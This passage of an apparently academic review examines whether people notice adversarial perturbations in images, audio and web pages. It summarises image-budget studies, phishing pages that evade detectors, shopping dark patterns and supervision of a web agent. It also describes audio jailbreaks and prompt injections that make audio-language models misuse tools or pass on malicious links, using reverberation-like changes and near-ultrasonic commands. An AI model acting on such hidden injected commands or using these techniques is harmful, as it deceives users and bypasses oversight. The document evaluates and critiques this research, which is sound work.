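Chance is an unlikely explanation. Redgrave and Czajka collected about 3,300 judgements at each ε, from 330 participants who each judged ten images per level, drawn from a pool of 1,000 photographs. Zhao and colleagues do not state how many people were in each of their ten groups, but the groups' hit rates had a standard deviation of less than two percentage points. But they used only 25 altered images per condition, so an unusual selection could have moved the average.

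The examples and the repeated birds seem the most likely causes, but nobody has varied them separately. Until someone does, 80% is best read as what people can achieve at 8/255 on favourable pictures after a short briefing, and 27% as what they achieve when they know some images are altered but not what the alteration looks like. Neither figure applies to people who are not looking for tampering.

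### Four attacks at the same limit

In a further experiment, Zhao and colleagues held ε at 16/255 and varied the attack. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each of four attacks. All 40 were perturbed, but the researchers told participants that exactly half were and asked them to select the 20 that looked most perturbed.

| Attack | Share selected | Typical change per value | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|
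| AnyAttack | 84% | 14.5 steps | 24.9 dB |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.3 steps | 24.4 dB |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 11.2 steps | 27.1 dB |
| M-Attack | 30% | 9.2 steps | 28.9 dB |

The last two columns convert the average L2 figures that Zhao and colleagues give for each attack at this limit.

Each participant had to choose 20 of the 40 images, so the four shares must average 50%. The shares rank the attacks but do not measure how often people would notice any one of them in isolation. The 32% for M-Attack-V2 would have been higher if the other attacks had been fainter. The experiment included no clean images, so it cannot provide a false-alarm rate or d′.

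The ranking is still evidence against treating ε as a measure of visibility. All four attacks had the same limit, yet people selected images from AnyAttack almost three times as often as those from M-Attack. Part of the reason is that some attacks use more of the allowed change, which the L2 norm measures. People more often selected images from the two attacks with the larger typical change. But AnyAttack changed the pixels slightly less than SSA-CWA did, and people selected its images far more often. M-Attack-V2 changed the pixels about a fifth more than M-Attack did, but the difference in selection was too small to be meaningful with ten participants. The pattern of a perturbation evidently matters as well as its amount, and pixel norms don't measure the pattern.

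### Setting the change by hand

Sen and colleagues tested this more systematically by letting participants adjust the perturbation themselves. Participants started from a clean 299 by 299 pixel photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat, and pressed an arrow key to strengthen one kind of change a step at a time. They were asked to stop when the picture became just noticeably different. They had to remember the original but could step back to it at any time, so this was a comparison task with unlimited time.

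The researchers tested ten kinds of change on each photograph. Two came from standard attacks on a classifier. The other eight shifted a chosen set of pixel values by equal amounts, and the set ranged from one colour channel of a single pixel to every value in the picture. 68 people took part through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, and the researchers kept the 42 who passed four attention checks, in which heavy noise appeared suddenly at step 20.

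The norm at which people stopped adjusting a given photograph depended on the kind of change they were making, which would not happen if the norm matched human vision. On the cat, the median participant stopped at an L∞ change of 35 steps when it covered a rectangle of 8 by 12 pixels, but at 12 steps when it covered a square of 101 by 101. On the macaw, the median L2 norm was about 1,049 for noise from one of the attacks. It was over four times as large, at 4,402, for a change that moved every value equally towards the middle of the range, which mostly lowers the contrast.

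These results count against particular norms. To rule out all of them at once, Sen and colleagues used changes that every p-norm scores identically. If a change moves s values by a steps each, then

‖δ‖ₚ = a · s^(1/p)

Two such changes with the same s and a have the same norm for every p, so no choice of p can explain why people noticed some of them sooner than others. On the cat, both changes altered 288 red values. The median participant stopped at 62 steps when these were scattered over the picture and at 37 when they surrounded the eyes. Colour had a similar effect on the panda, where the median was 57.5 steps for 288 scattered red values and 31 when the same number of values made up all three colours of 96 pixels.

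In the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at an average of 6.5 steps, but a change to the whole picture only at 9.9, even though the larger change includes the smaller. The researchers suspect that the square's edge stood out against the black and white fur.

The same data give a rough threshold for real adversarial noise. For the one-step attack of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy on the panda, the median participant stopped when the changes added up to 1,068,581 steps over 268,203 values, or about 4 steps each. Since that attack changes nearly every value by the same amount, ε was about 4/255, half the customary limit. This estimate comes from a single photograph, and the viewers could flip back to the original, but it is close to the level at which Redgrave and Czajka's participants began to flag most of the birds.

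### One second to compare

People are much worse at noticing perturbations when they have little time. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi showed participants one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image for a second, and asked whether the two images were the same. Most pairs were a photograph and an altered version of it. They collected about 14,000 answers on 2,800 pairs, covering seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. As a check, they included pairs of identical images, and participants called 4.1% of those different.

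| L∞ limit | Pairs called different | Approximate d′ |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 7% | 0.26 |
| 4/255 | 11% | 0.51 |
| 8/255 | 39% | 1.46 |

The d′ values are calculated by counting identical pairs as clean images. They are approximate because judging whether two images are the same combines two uncertain impressions, so the simple formula tends to understate sensitivity.

At 4/255, these viewers' detection rate was barely above their false-alarm rate, although the median participant in Sen and colleagues' study had noticed noise of about that size on the panda. Viewing time and the blank screen between images probably explain the difference, since a viewer who can flip directly between two images sees the noise flicker. The perturbations may also have looked different, because Laidlaw and colleagues generated each one by attacking a classifier hardened against that attack.

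Access to the original does not by itself make people better at noticing perturbations. At 8/255, participants who saw both versions for a second each reported a difference in 39% of pairs, while Redgrave and Czajka's participants, who judged images singly, flagged more than 80%. Anyone who calls a budget imperceptible should therefore state the viewing time and what the viewer knows, as well as ε.

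### Whether LPIPS predicts what people notice

Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a computed score that could stand in for these viewers, and chose LPIPS. The score comes from running both images through a neural network trained to recognise objects and recording how strongly the units in each layer respond. After scaling, so that large layers don't dominate, the responses to an image x form one long list φ(x). The distance between two images is

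d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖₂

The score is an L2 norm over a network's internal responses instead of pixels. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, the score correlated with perceptibility at r = 0.94. Even a network with random, untrained weights gave a better correlation than the pixel L2 norm.

That does not necessarily contradict Sen and colleagues, who rejected a distance based on a neural network along with every pixel norm, the structural score SSIM and a measure that compares the images' overall distributions of pixel values, because they tested a different network distance. It used only the last hidden layer of a classifier called Inception V3, which represents how the network classifies the picture. Adversarial noise is designed to disturb that representation. On the macaw, changes that people found just noticeable had a median distance of 13.6 when they came from an attack and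 1.8 when they were scattered red dots. LPIPS also uses the earlier layers, which respond to edges and textures, so it may not share this fault, but Sen and colleagues did not test it.

The two teams also set different standards. Sen and colleagues asked whether people start to notice every kind of change to a photograph at the same value of a measure. Laidlaw and colleagues' correlation of 0.94 is between two averages for each attack at each strength, the mean LPIPS distance and the share of pairs that people called different. A measure can rank such averages well and still be wrong about many individual images. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested only attacks on whole photographs, whereas Sen and colleagues included artificial changes as small as one pixel, which are a harder but less realistic test.

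Both studies found that pixel norms fail, but neither shows whether LPIPS would pass the stricter test. Sen and colleagues looked for the measure that varied least among just-noticeable images, and the best they tested was the pixel 3-norm, which is rarely used. Both teams published their data, so another researcher could compute LPIPS on the panda, macaw and cat images without recruiting participants.

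Two of Laidlaw and colleagues' attacks, PPGD and LPA, work under an explicit LPIPS limit, but people noticed LPA's changes more often at the same limit. At a limit of 0.5, people called 9% of the PPGD pairs and 27% of the LPA pairs different. At a limit of 1, they called 25% and 45% different. PPGD may simply have used less of its allowance, as M-Attack does with its pixel budget. Even so, reporting only that an attack stayed within an LPIPS limit doesn't establish how visible it was.

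### An attack next to a JPEG and a crop

LPIPS distances mean little to most readers. Laidlaw and colleagues' percentages also don't carry over to other papers, because their version of LPIPS leaves out weights that the metric's inventors had fitted to human judgements. One solution is to compare an attack with everyday edits. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, August 2026) makes this comparison for an attack at 8/255 that distorts a model's confidence in its answer without changing the answer.

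| Change to the image | LPIPS (lower is closer) | SSIM (higher is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG re-encoding at quality 95 | 0.006 | 0.967 |
| Attack at 8/255 | 0.067 | 0.892 |
| Cropping two pixels and resizing | 0.074 | 0.696 |

Measured by LPIPS, the attack changes images on average about as much as the crop does and eleven times as much as the re-encoding. Measured by SSIM, it changes them much less than the crop does. The researchers describe the change as small but "not strictly imperceptible", and say it is visible on close inspection in a minority of images. Some images change much more than the average, with LPIPS distances up to 0.385.

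The crop is a weaker reference than it looks, because trimming two pixels and resizing moves every edge slightly. This worsens computed scores, as Sharif and colleagues found with rotated and shifted photographs, but a person who sees only the cropped picture would find no grain or blotches in it. An attack with the same LPIPS distance may leave visible noise on a plain wall. The JPEG comparison is more informative, since compression also leaves marks in the picture, and the attack scores clearly worse than JPEG. But quality 95 is close to lossless, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not ask anyone to look at the images, so whether people would mistake the attack for ordinary compression is untested.

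### Noticing noise and misreading the picture

Unlike these participants, those in Sharif and colleagues' experiment had to name what a picture showed. Most could still do so for small photographs with three times the customary perturbation. Redgrave and Czajka's participants could already see the noise in bird photographs when the perturbation was a third of that size or less.

The two usual reasons for limiting ε require different experiments. Goodfellow's reason, that a small change lets researchers keep the original label, needs a recognition test. For ordinary photographs, limits of 8/255 and even 16/255 are well below the point where people stop recognizing the content. The other reason, that an honest user will not become suspicious, needs a detection test, and the same limits seem to allow changes that a user could notice. Researchers therefore shouldn't cite people's correct answers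 about a picture's content as evidence that an attack is stealthy.

Attacks like M-Attack-V2 are meant to make a model interpret one picture as another. Zhao and colleagues observe that in their successful attacks, the perturbation shows clearer shapes related to the target picture. A viewer who recognized such a shape would learn what the attacker wanted the model to see, which is more useful than knowing that the image is noisy. Participants in their experiment could answer only "perturbed" or "clean", so it could not record whether anyone recognized a shape.

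## Listening experiments and signal-to-noise limits for audio attacks

A listener might notice a crackle in an altered recording, make out words that don't belong there, or suspect tampering, and any of these can happen without the others. Most people would blame a crackle in a voicemail on the phone line, but a clear voice telling a smart speaker to unlock the door would alarm anyone in the room. Audio attacks usually have a limit on the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the power of the original sound relative to that of the added noise. This limit doesn't measure whether people make out words or suspect tampering, and it is a poor guide even to whether they hear the noise.

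### Why one SNR figure does not fix audibility

Audio attacks are commonly held to a minimum signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 20 dB. *SirenAttack* (2019) attributes this figure to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, as the level at which noise becomes imperceptible, but accepts lower values for its own attack. In *Hearing the Unspoken*, Xie, Cullen and colleagues (2026) call 20 dB a realistic constraint, but they used no listeners in their tests. At 20 dB, their attack on live transcription raised the share of words transcribed wrongly from 2% to as much as 35.6%, while white noise at the same SNR made almost no difference. They prefer SNR to an L∞ limit because the ear responds to energy, not to the size of individual samples. However, SNR measured over a whole recording doesn't match hearing either, because the ear does not add up energy over the whole recording.

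In an effect called masking, a loud sound makes the ear less sensitive to quieter sounds at nearby frequencies while it lasts and for a moment before and after. Hiss can be inaudible under a loud vowel but obvious in the pause that follows, and a low hum does little to hide a high whistle. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) does not measure these differences in audibility.

Averaging also hides short bursts. Suppose a ten-second recording of steady speech has an SNR of 30 dB, but all the noise falls within a tenth of a second. During that burst the noise has 100 times its average power, so the SNR is only 10 dB. If the burst falls in a pause, no speech masks it. For the same reason, the SNR depends on how much of the recording researchers include in the calculation. Xie and colleagues include only the three seconds they attack, which is the stricter choice. Over a 15-second recording of constant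 loudness, the same noise would give an SNR of 27 dB.

An SNR also depends on which recording counts as the original. *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2019) attacks spectrograms, which are pictures of a sound's frequencies over time, and converts them back to audio. For one type of spectrogram, the conversion is so noisy that even unaltered sound comes back with an SNR below 20 dB. The paper calls SNR "quite misleading" in this case, because the conversion noise masks the perturbation.

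*Fooling End-to-end Speaker Verification by Adversarial Examples* (Kreuk, Adi and colleagues, 2018) used an ABX test to check whether people could hear its perturbations. Each listener heard A and B, one of them altered, then X, a repeat of one of the two, and had to say which one X matched. Guessing gives 50%. With eight listeners for each of 50 pairs, 54% of answers were correct. However, the researchers had passed both versions through a similar noisy conversion. People could hardly hear the perturbation over that noise, but they might have heard it on a clean recording.

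Some researchers add scores designed to approximate human hearing, such as PESQ, which predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality. *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Audio Adversarial Examples for Speaker Recognition* (2022) uses both SNR and PESQ but acknowledges that nobody knows how closely they match human hearing. For music, *Training a Perceptual Model for Evaluating Auditory Similarity in Music Adversarial Attack* (2025) tested existing scores against listeners' judgements of altered clips. Its 18,000 pairs came from 1,000 tracks and six kinds of perturbation. It concluded that a new model was needed to match what people hear more closely.

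### Limits based on masking

In 2019, two teams attacking speech recognition systems, one led by Schönherr and the other by Qin, set limits based on masking. The method divides a recording into short time slices and frequency bands. For each combination, it estimates the loudest added sound that the original would hide. The perturbation then has to satisfy

P(t, f) ≤ θ(t, f) for every time slice t and frequency band f

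where P is the power of the perturbation and θ is the masking threshold. The estimates come from a model of hearing like the one MP3 encoders use to decide which parts of a sound to discard. This gives the attacker a generous budget under loud speech and very little in a pause.

Masking made the attacks harder to hear but not inaudible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, tested altered speech designed to still work when played through a loudspeaker. Listeners judged it different from the clean recording 95% of the time without masking and 71% with it. When asked to pick out the original, they were right 97% of the time without masking and 89% with it. Listeners who compared the two altered versions directly found the masked one less distorted 91% of the time.

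In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) attacked models that remove background noise from speech, making them output gibberish. They lowered every masking threshold by 12 dB, which cuts the permitted power to about a sixteenth, because people had still heard earlier masked attacks. They also accounted for masking just before and after a loud sound. In simulated playback through a room, the attack needed more power, so they lowered the thresholds by only 6 dB and reported slight crackling.

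A defence can remove much of the masked noise in an attack because that noise is, by design, mostly sound that people don't need. In *Dompteur*, Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) built a speech recogniser that discards the parts of a recording people can't hear, which forces the attacker to use the parts people can hear. They confirmed this with a large listening test in which people rated altered clips against the original. A masking limit can therefore describe human hearing well and still be a poor budget for an attacker who faces such a filter.

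### What 15 expert listeners can establish

Schwarzer and colleagues ran an ABX test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers from an industrial laboratory. Each participant judged 12 pairs of five-second clips on their own equipment, with no time limit. Average accuracy was 59%, with a one-sided 95% lower bound of 47.8%, so the result was not significantly above guessing. The team concluded that the noise was "generally imperceptible".

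The evidence for that conclusion is fairly weak. If the uncertainty is about as large upward as downward, true accuracy could be near 70%. Suppose that on each trial a listener either hears the difference and answers correctly, or guesses. Then 59% accuracy would mean that listeners heard the difference on 18% of trials, and 70% would mean 40%. The test can rule out that every expert hears the noise every time, but experts could still hear it fairly often.

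The result also depends on the statistical test. Treating all 180 answers as independent would make 59% accuracy significantly better than chance (p ≈ 0.01). But everyone heard the same clips, so a few unusually noisy clips or perceptive participants could have produced much of the effect. Schwarzer and colleagues rightly allowed for both, and they acknowledge that a less conservative test might have found significance. They also report that accuracy varied substantially between people and between clips. Some clips may therefore be easy to spot even though average accuracy is near chance, and an attacker who can't tell which ones risks detection with each.

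ABX is also a hard task, because the listener has to compare three sounds from memory. Under the standard model of the test, 59% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1. That is similar to the 0.88 calculated for M-Attack-V2 images at 8/255, where the perturbations are visible. However, these listeners were specialists comparing each clip with its original. An ordinary person on a video call has neither their training nor the clean version, so they could well miss the attack even if an expert can sometimes hear it.

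### Understanding the words through the noise

*When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) presents WhisperInject, an attack on models that process audio directly. It alters a harmless spoken question, such as one about the weather, so that the model gives a harmful answer. On average across five openly available models, it succeeded on 46% to 75% of requests from one standard set and 71% to 81% from another, depending on which automated judge assessed the answers.

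Five people who did not know what the clips would contain each listened to 66 of them and identified the spoken content correctly all 330 times. This shows that the original words remained intelligible, but not that the noise was inaudible, since people can follow speech through a great deal of noise. The researchers do not claim inaudibility; they say they aimed to keep the message recognisable and concede that the clips may contain "noticeable distortion".

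Even as a test of intelligibility, the experiment was easy because its 66 clips used only two phrases. Each listener heard the same few words dozens of times, which the researchers acknowledge may have helped. Six other people also recognised the phrase every time, but their instructions told them what it was and asked whether the clip sounded like it.

A person checking recordings for forbidden requests might still pass one of these clips because the words are innocent, but they might reject it if they wondered why a question about the weather was so distorted.

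In *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, Yakura and Sakuma (2018) tested separately whether listeners noticed a hidden command and whether they could understand it. They hid commands in sound played over the air and recruited 25 people for each of six clips. Participants heard a clip three times. They first said whether they noticed anything abnormal, then were told it contained a voice and wrote down any words they heard, and finally chose the hidden phrase from a list of eight. For five of the six clips, only one or two people chose correctly, fewer than the roughly three expected from guessing.

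That is good evidence that people could not understand the hidden command. Yakura and Sakuma went further, concluding that the clips "sound like mere noise and are almost unnoticeable", but a clip that sounds like mere noise can still be very noticeable. In their attack, unlike in WhisperInject, the attacker wants the added words to be unintelligible, so a high score on a word-recognition test would mean the attack had failed.

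### A larger budget without a stronger attack

WhisperInject limits how much any sample of the waveform can change, on an amplitude scale from −1 to 1. The researchers tested three limits on one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, with 23 harmful requests. They also computed STOI, which predicts how intelligible speech is and has a maximum of 1.

| Largest change to a sample | Success (StrongREJECT judge) | Success (LlamaGuard judge) | STOI |
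|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 87.0% | 91.3% | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 65.2% | 82.6% | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 91.3% | 0.59 |

Attack success did not rise steadily with the budget, though predicted intelligibility fell steadily. A larger budget can't make the best possible attack weaker, because it allows every change that a smaller one does. The dip at 0.3 must therefore come from the perturbation search, the judges or chance. The drop from 87.0% to 65.2% is a difference of five requests out of 23.

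The experiment suggests that raising the limit above 0.2 does little to improve this attack. It doesn't show how well the attack works at smaller limits, where success presumably falls at some point. A limit of 0.2 is already large. Speech is well below its peak amplitude most of the time, so noise that used the full 0.2 could be about as loud as the voice. Finding out whether an inaudible version would work requires results at much smaller limits.

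A noise limit also does not capture how fragile the attack can be. On the same model, converting the altered audio to MP3 at 128 kbps cut the success rate from 87.0% to 26.1%. On another model, Phi-4-Multimodal, the same conversion left the rate unchanged at 69.6%. If a clip passes through a messaging service, the attack's success may therefore depend more on the service's compression than on the noise limit.

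### Reverberation in place of added noise

A user who is listening for anything odd is likely to notice WhisperInject. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, consider an attacker who controls only a recording that an honest user gives to an assistant, perhaps for transcription. Their attack, AudioHijack, reshapes the recording rather than adding noise to it, so that the change resembles the echo of a room.

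The researchers tried to make 13 models misbehave in six ways, including refusing requests, passing on a malicious link and misusing tools. Average success rates ranged from 79% to 96% across the six types of misbehaviour, with user instructions the attacker had not seen. Building the attack required access to a model's internals, but recordings made using open models also worked on commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral. The recordings triggered unauthorised tool use 41% to 65% of the time on the three agents tested.

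The team assessed stealth by computing SNR, PESQ, STOI and a measure of spectral difference. The results for speech on the first three are below.

| Kind of change | SNR | PESQ | STOI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise with an L∞ limit | 9.9 dB | 1.18 | 0.77 |
| Added noise with an L2 penalty | 22.2 dB | 2.23 | 0.90 |
| Reverberation-like change | 29.3 dB | 3.16 | 0.92 |

The reverberation-like change does best on all three, but the comparison favours it. Chen, Wang and colleagues measured the two kinds of added noise against the original recording, but measured their own method against a copy to which they had already added ordinary reverberation. The 29.3 dB therefore reflects only how far the attack departs from ordinary reverberation, not the reverberation itself.

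There is a case for adjusting the SNR to allow for reverberation, because ordinary reverberation can change a waveform a great deal, much as a slight rotation changes a photograph's pixels, and people still accept it as the sound of a room. A user who has never heard the original can judge only whether the recording sounds natural, and the adjusted SNR is a reasonable first check of that. But it can't show that the altered version is indistinguishable from the original, which is the paper's goal. A user who knows the song, or who recorded the meeting in a quiet office, might well find the echo odd.

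The paper includes no listening experiment, and its ethics statement confirms that the work involved no human subjects. It calls the attack "highly imperceptible" based on computed scores and spectrograms. Even a PESQ of 3.16 is well below the scale's maximum of about 4.5. It is plausible that people would accept the change as room echo, and a simple experiment could test this by mixing altered clips with naturally echoing ones.

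### Commands outside the range of hearing

SNR can also overstate how audible an attack is. Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sirens' Whisper*, send spoken commands at frequencies near or above the upper limit of human hearing. The receiving microphone distorts them into a signal that the assistant processes as speech. The added sound may be powerful, but people miss it because of its frequency. The range of human hearing and the capabilities of ordinary loudspeakers and microphones limit this attacker.

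The team tested this on 32 people, who sat about a metre from a loudspeaker and took ABX tests against five backgrounds, including a quiet room, a restaurant and a street. Accuracy ranged from 47.5% to 52.5% and did not differ significantly from chance in any setting. Participants also rated how similar the two versions sounded, and the average was at least 4.92 out of 5 in every setting. This is stronger evidence than the 59% in the denoising study, since accuracy stayed close to 50% in all five settings, including the quiet room.

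However, the participants were 21 to 63 years old. The study included no children or teenagers, who are the most likely to hear such a sound because sensitivity to very high frequencies declines with age. A result from adults in a laboratory does not establish whether a family would notice the attack at home.

Ling and colleagues used the channel to jailbreak voice-driven models, and up to 94% of attempts on commercial models avoided a refusal. An attacker has no obvious reason to make somebody else's assistant produce a forbidden answer, especially one the owner may hear. The researchers treat jailbreaks as a test case and argue that the same channel could carry other commands. A command to make an unauthorised purchase would give the attacker a clearer motive.

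### Attacks with no noise to limit

In *Now You Hear Me*, Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) jailbreak models using only the words and delivery of a synthetic voice. They place a harmful request inside a story, which the voice reads in one of five styles, such as commanding, warm or urgent. There is no original recording and no added noise, so an SNR would be meaningless.

For a story-based jailbreak on one standard set of requests, GPT-4o Realtime complied with 44% of the written versions and 58% of the spoken ones. Speech raised success from 86% to 89% on Gemini 2.0 Flash but lowered it from 99% to 85% on Qwen2.5-Omni. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of tone, because they also switch from text to audio and report the best of the five speaking styles. A second experiment, with a different jailbreak, came closer to isolating it by using speech throughout. Success on Gemini rose from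 89.6% in a standard voice to 98.3% when the researchers kept the most effective style in each round of refinement. Some of that gain may come from the extra attempts the attacker gets by trying several styles.

Anyone in the room would understand a harmful request spoken aloud, which doesn't matter to a malicious user speaking to his own device but would immediately expose a third-party attacker. In *AUDIOJAILBREAK*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2025) study a third-party attacker who plays a sound just after the user has finished speaking. They argue that limiting the size of a perturbation is not enough, because a victim who understands a harmful instruction will be alarmed however faint the added noise is. They therefore try to hide the attacker's intent, for instance by using harmless speech or music as the starting sound.

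When a single sound had to work after many different user requests, it succeeded at least 76% of the time on the models tested, and 70% of the time when played over the air. The victim may hear the sound, provided it seems to have an innocent explanation. The researchers also consider whether a slow reply would arouse suspicion, which a limit on the waveform would not address. They estimate a total delay of 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, within the two seconds they expect users to tolerate.

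### What listeners were asked

Other experiments use tasks closer to what a user faces. *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023) asked 25 colleagues and friends whether a single clip was clean or contained unusual noise or manipulation, and gave them a separate transcription task. The online player displayed a small image of each clip's waveform, which could have given participants a visual clue. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021) had volunteers label clips at several SNRs as normal, noise or talking, and recorded whether they could recognise more than half the content after one or two hearings. A "normal" label is closer to what a stealthy attacker needs than a failure to tell two clips apart.

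Comparison tests also need to check for false alarms. *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* (2022) asked 35 people whether the two clips in each of 30 pairs differed, and included nine identical pairs as a check.

| Study | Task | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Qin and colleagues | Compare altered speech with the clean recording | Hearing a difference |
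| Kreuk and colleagues | ABX | Hearing a difference |
| *On the robustness of non-intrusive speech quality model by adversarial examples* | Say whether two clips differ | Hearing a difference |
| Ling and colleagues | ABX and similarity ratings | Hearing a difference |
| Schwarzer and colleagues | ABX, with separate transcription | Hearing a difference; understanding the words |
| *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* | Identify the spoken phrase | Understanding the original words |
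| Yakura and Sakuma | Report anything abnormal, then identify the hidden phrase | Noticing something odd; understanding the hidden words |
| *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* | Judge whether a single clip is clean, with separate transcription | Suspicion when asked to look for tampering; understanding the words |
| *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* | Label a clip as normal, noise or talking | Whether it passes as normal; understanding the words |
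| Chen, Wang and colleagues; Xie and colleagues | No listeners | Computed scores only |

Even in the tasks that come closest to measuring suspicion, listeners still have to judge the sound. Someone asked whether a clip is clean will pay attention to a faint crackle that they might ignore while cooking dinner. They may also dismiss an odd noise as a bad recording, because its cause doesn't matter in the experiment.

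## Whether people notice attacks in ordinary use

In most experiments on altered images and recordings, participants know to look or listen for changes. Noticing changes is harder in ordinary use, because users are busy with something else and haven't been told to expect them.

Viewers who haven't been told to look for deepfakes (videos of people generated or altered with AI) can be bad at spotting them. In *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), participants watched two videos, believing the study was about communication styles, and only afterwards judged whether the videos were real. They were right 51% of the time. Of the 4,032 videos they watched, 49% were deepfakes, and 1,429 of these fooled the viewer. Participants therefore identified about 28% of the deepfakes (the hit rate) and mistook about 27% of the real videos for deepfakes (the false-alarm rate), so d′ was close to zero.

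Warnings do not always help, however. In *Unmasking Illusions* (2024), people judged deepfakes with an average accuracy of 66%, and those warned about typical flaws did no better than the rest. This casts some doubt on how much the example images helped the 330 people who looked for noise in bird photographs, although seeing the noise may teach more than reading about it.

### Phishing pages that got past a filter

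A phishing page imitates a company's website so that visitors will enter a password or card number. Many security companies use machine learning to block such pages, so an attacker may alter a page until the filter lets it through. Because the altered page must still fool the visitor, researchers have a reason to test the same alteration on both models and people.

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, showed screenshots of webpages to 470 people in the United States. They told participants that the study was about phishing, so they treat the results as an upper bound on what users would catch. Each participant saw seven genuine pages and eight phishing pages. For half the participants, all eight were ordinary phishing pages. For the other half, four were phishing pages that the researchers had altered to evade their own detector, and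 four were real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Participants also explained their judgements in a comment box.

| Phishing page | Judged to be phishing | Comments naming the alteration |
|---|---|---|
| No alteration | 51% | – |
| Typos added | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Password shown as plain text | 56% | 11 of 137 |
| Row of images added at the bottom | 53% | 8 of 61 |
| Background replaced | 50% | 3 of 89 |
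| Real page that evaded a commercial detector | 63% | – |

Only the typos and the real attackers' pages raised detection significantly above the 51% for ordinary phishing. Replacing the background made no detectable difference, with an uncertainty of about seven percentage points either way. Even people who correctly rejected a page with a new background rarely gave the background as a reason. They may have noticed it without finding it suspicious, since the question asked only what had influenced their choice.

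In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) ran a survey that avoided any mention of phishing. They advertised it on social media as a "Website Content Perception Survey", and 126 people took part. Each saw 18 real phishing pages that had evaded a commercial detector, plus two genuine pages, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the screenshot showed a webpage of a popular brand. The phishing pages averaged about 4. The first five, mostly close imitations, averaged about 4.5, even though one had an altered footer and another had none.

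The researchers examined three of the pages more closely, using the answers of the 103 German-speaking participants. Only 8% gave the first page, an imitation of Instagram, a rating of 3 or lower. The figure was 16% for a Netflix imitation halfway through, and the doubters mentioned a squashed logo and odd lettering. It was 59% for a second Netflix imitation near the end, which had an outdated logo and the wrong colours and looked almost nothing like the real page. The other 41% still agreed with the statement.

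The wording of the statement weakens this result, because someone could agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page without having considered whether it is genuine. The wording may also explain why people who knew a brand gave its imitations slightly higher ratings. Yuan and colleagues argue that leaving participants uninformed can make their answers unreliable, while Draganovic and colleagues argue that telling them makes the results unrealistic. Both are right, and together the studies show what people catch when they are searching and suggest that they catch less when they aren't.

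### Whether expertise helped

Expertise helped only a little in either study. In the unprompted survey, 75 participants described themselves as heavily involved with IT, for work or out of interest. They rated the first four phishing pages 4.46 on average, not significantly different from the 4.56 given by people who used computers only for entertainment or when necessary. They were clearly more sceptical of the last ten, which they rated 3.65 on average, against 4.10 for the other group.

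The experts may have become suspicious sooner as odd pages accumulated, or they may have been better at spotting crude imitations, which came later because the researchers had deliberately put the hardest pages first. Because the order was fixed, the survey can't distinguish between these explanations. A user who meets a single altered input is more like a participant at the start of the survey, when expertise made no measurable difference.

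Among the people looking for phishing, already knowing about it raised accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, and knowledge of computer security had no detectable effect. People did slightly worse on brands whose websites they visited often. One participant called a fake Wells Fargo page "legitimately legit" after checking a Wells Fargo account just before the study.

### Shoppers who took additions for the website's own

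Participants in both phishing studies were examining screenshots. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) instead asked 29 participants to complete between 10 and 20 shopping tasks on live websites, describing the study as a simulated online shopping experiment. A browser extension secretly added a dark pattern to a page in each task. Dark patterns are designs that push people into choices they did not intend, such as a preselected protection plan.

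Afterwards, the researchers asked whether anything had seemed unusual, and why there had been so many pop-ups and offers. Even with that hint, 25 of the 29 participants believed the additions came from the websites. Of the four who suspected the researchers, one had found a single pop-up odd and another had noticed similar designs on different websites. A third said the pop-ups were realistic enough to ignore for someone less conscious of being in a study.

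People often avoided a manipulation without suspecting its source. They avoided 86% of pop-up advertisements, and several described closing pop-ups by reflex. They avoided only 44% of preselected options and 18% of designs that hid information, such as an extra fee that appeared only after a click.

These participants were young, with a median age of 25, and all shopped online at least weekly, so they were used to clutter. The researchers could also match each site's style because they could rewrite any part of a page, which an outsider who posts a review or buys an advertisement cannot do. The result shows that people accept conspicuous additions that suit a shopping site, but it does not show that a typical attacker could produce them.

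### Supervising an agent

When an agent shops for a user, the user may watch it work. *VPI-Bench* (2025), which tests how agents respond to visible planted instructions, assumes that nobody is watching, but acknowledges that real users might see the instructions and intervene. Whether users do so depends on what they look at while supervising the agent.

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 22 people and 16 mock websites, each containing one dark pattern. Each participant completed eight tasks alone. For the other eight, they watched a recording of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording, let it continue, or skip the task to show disapproval. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about manipulation.

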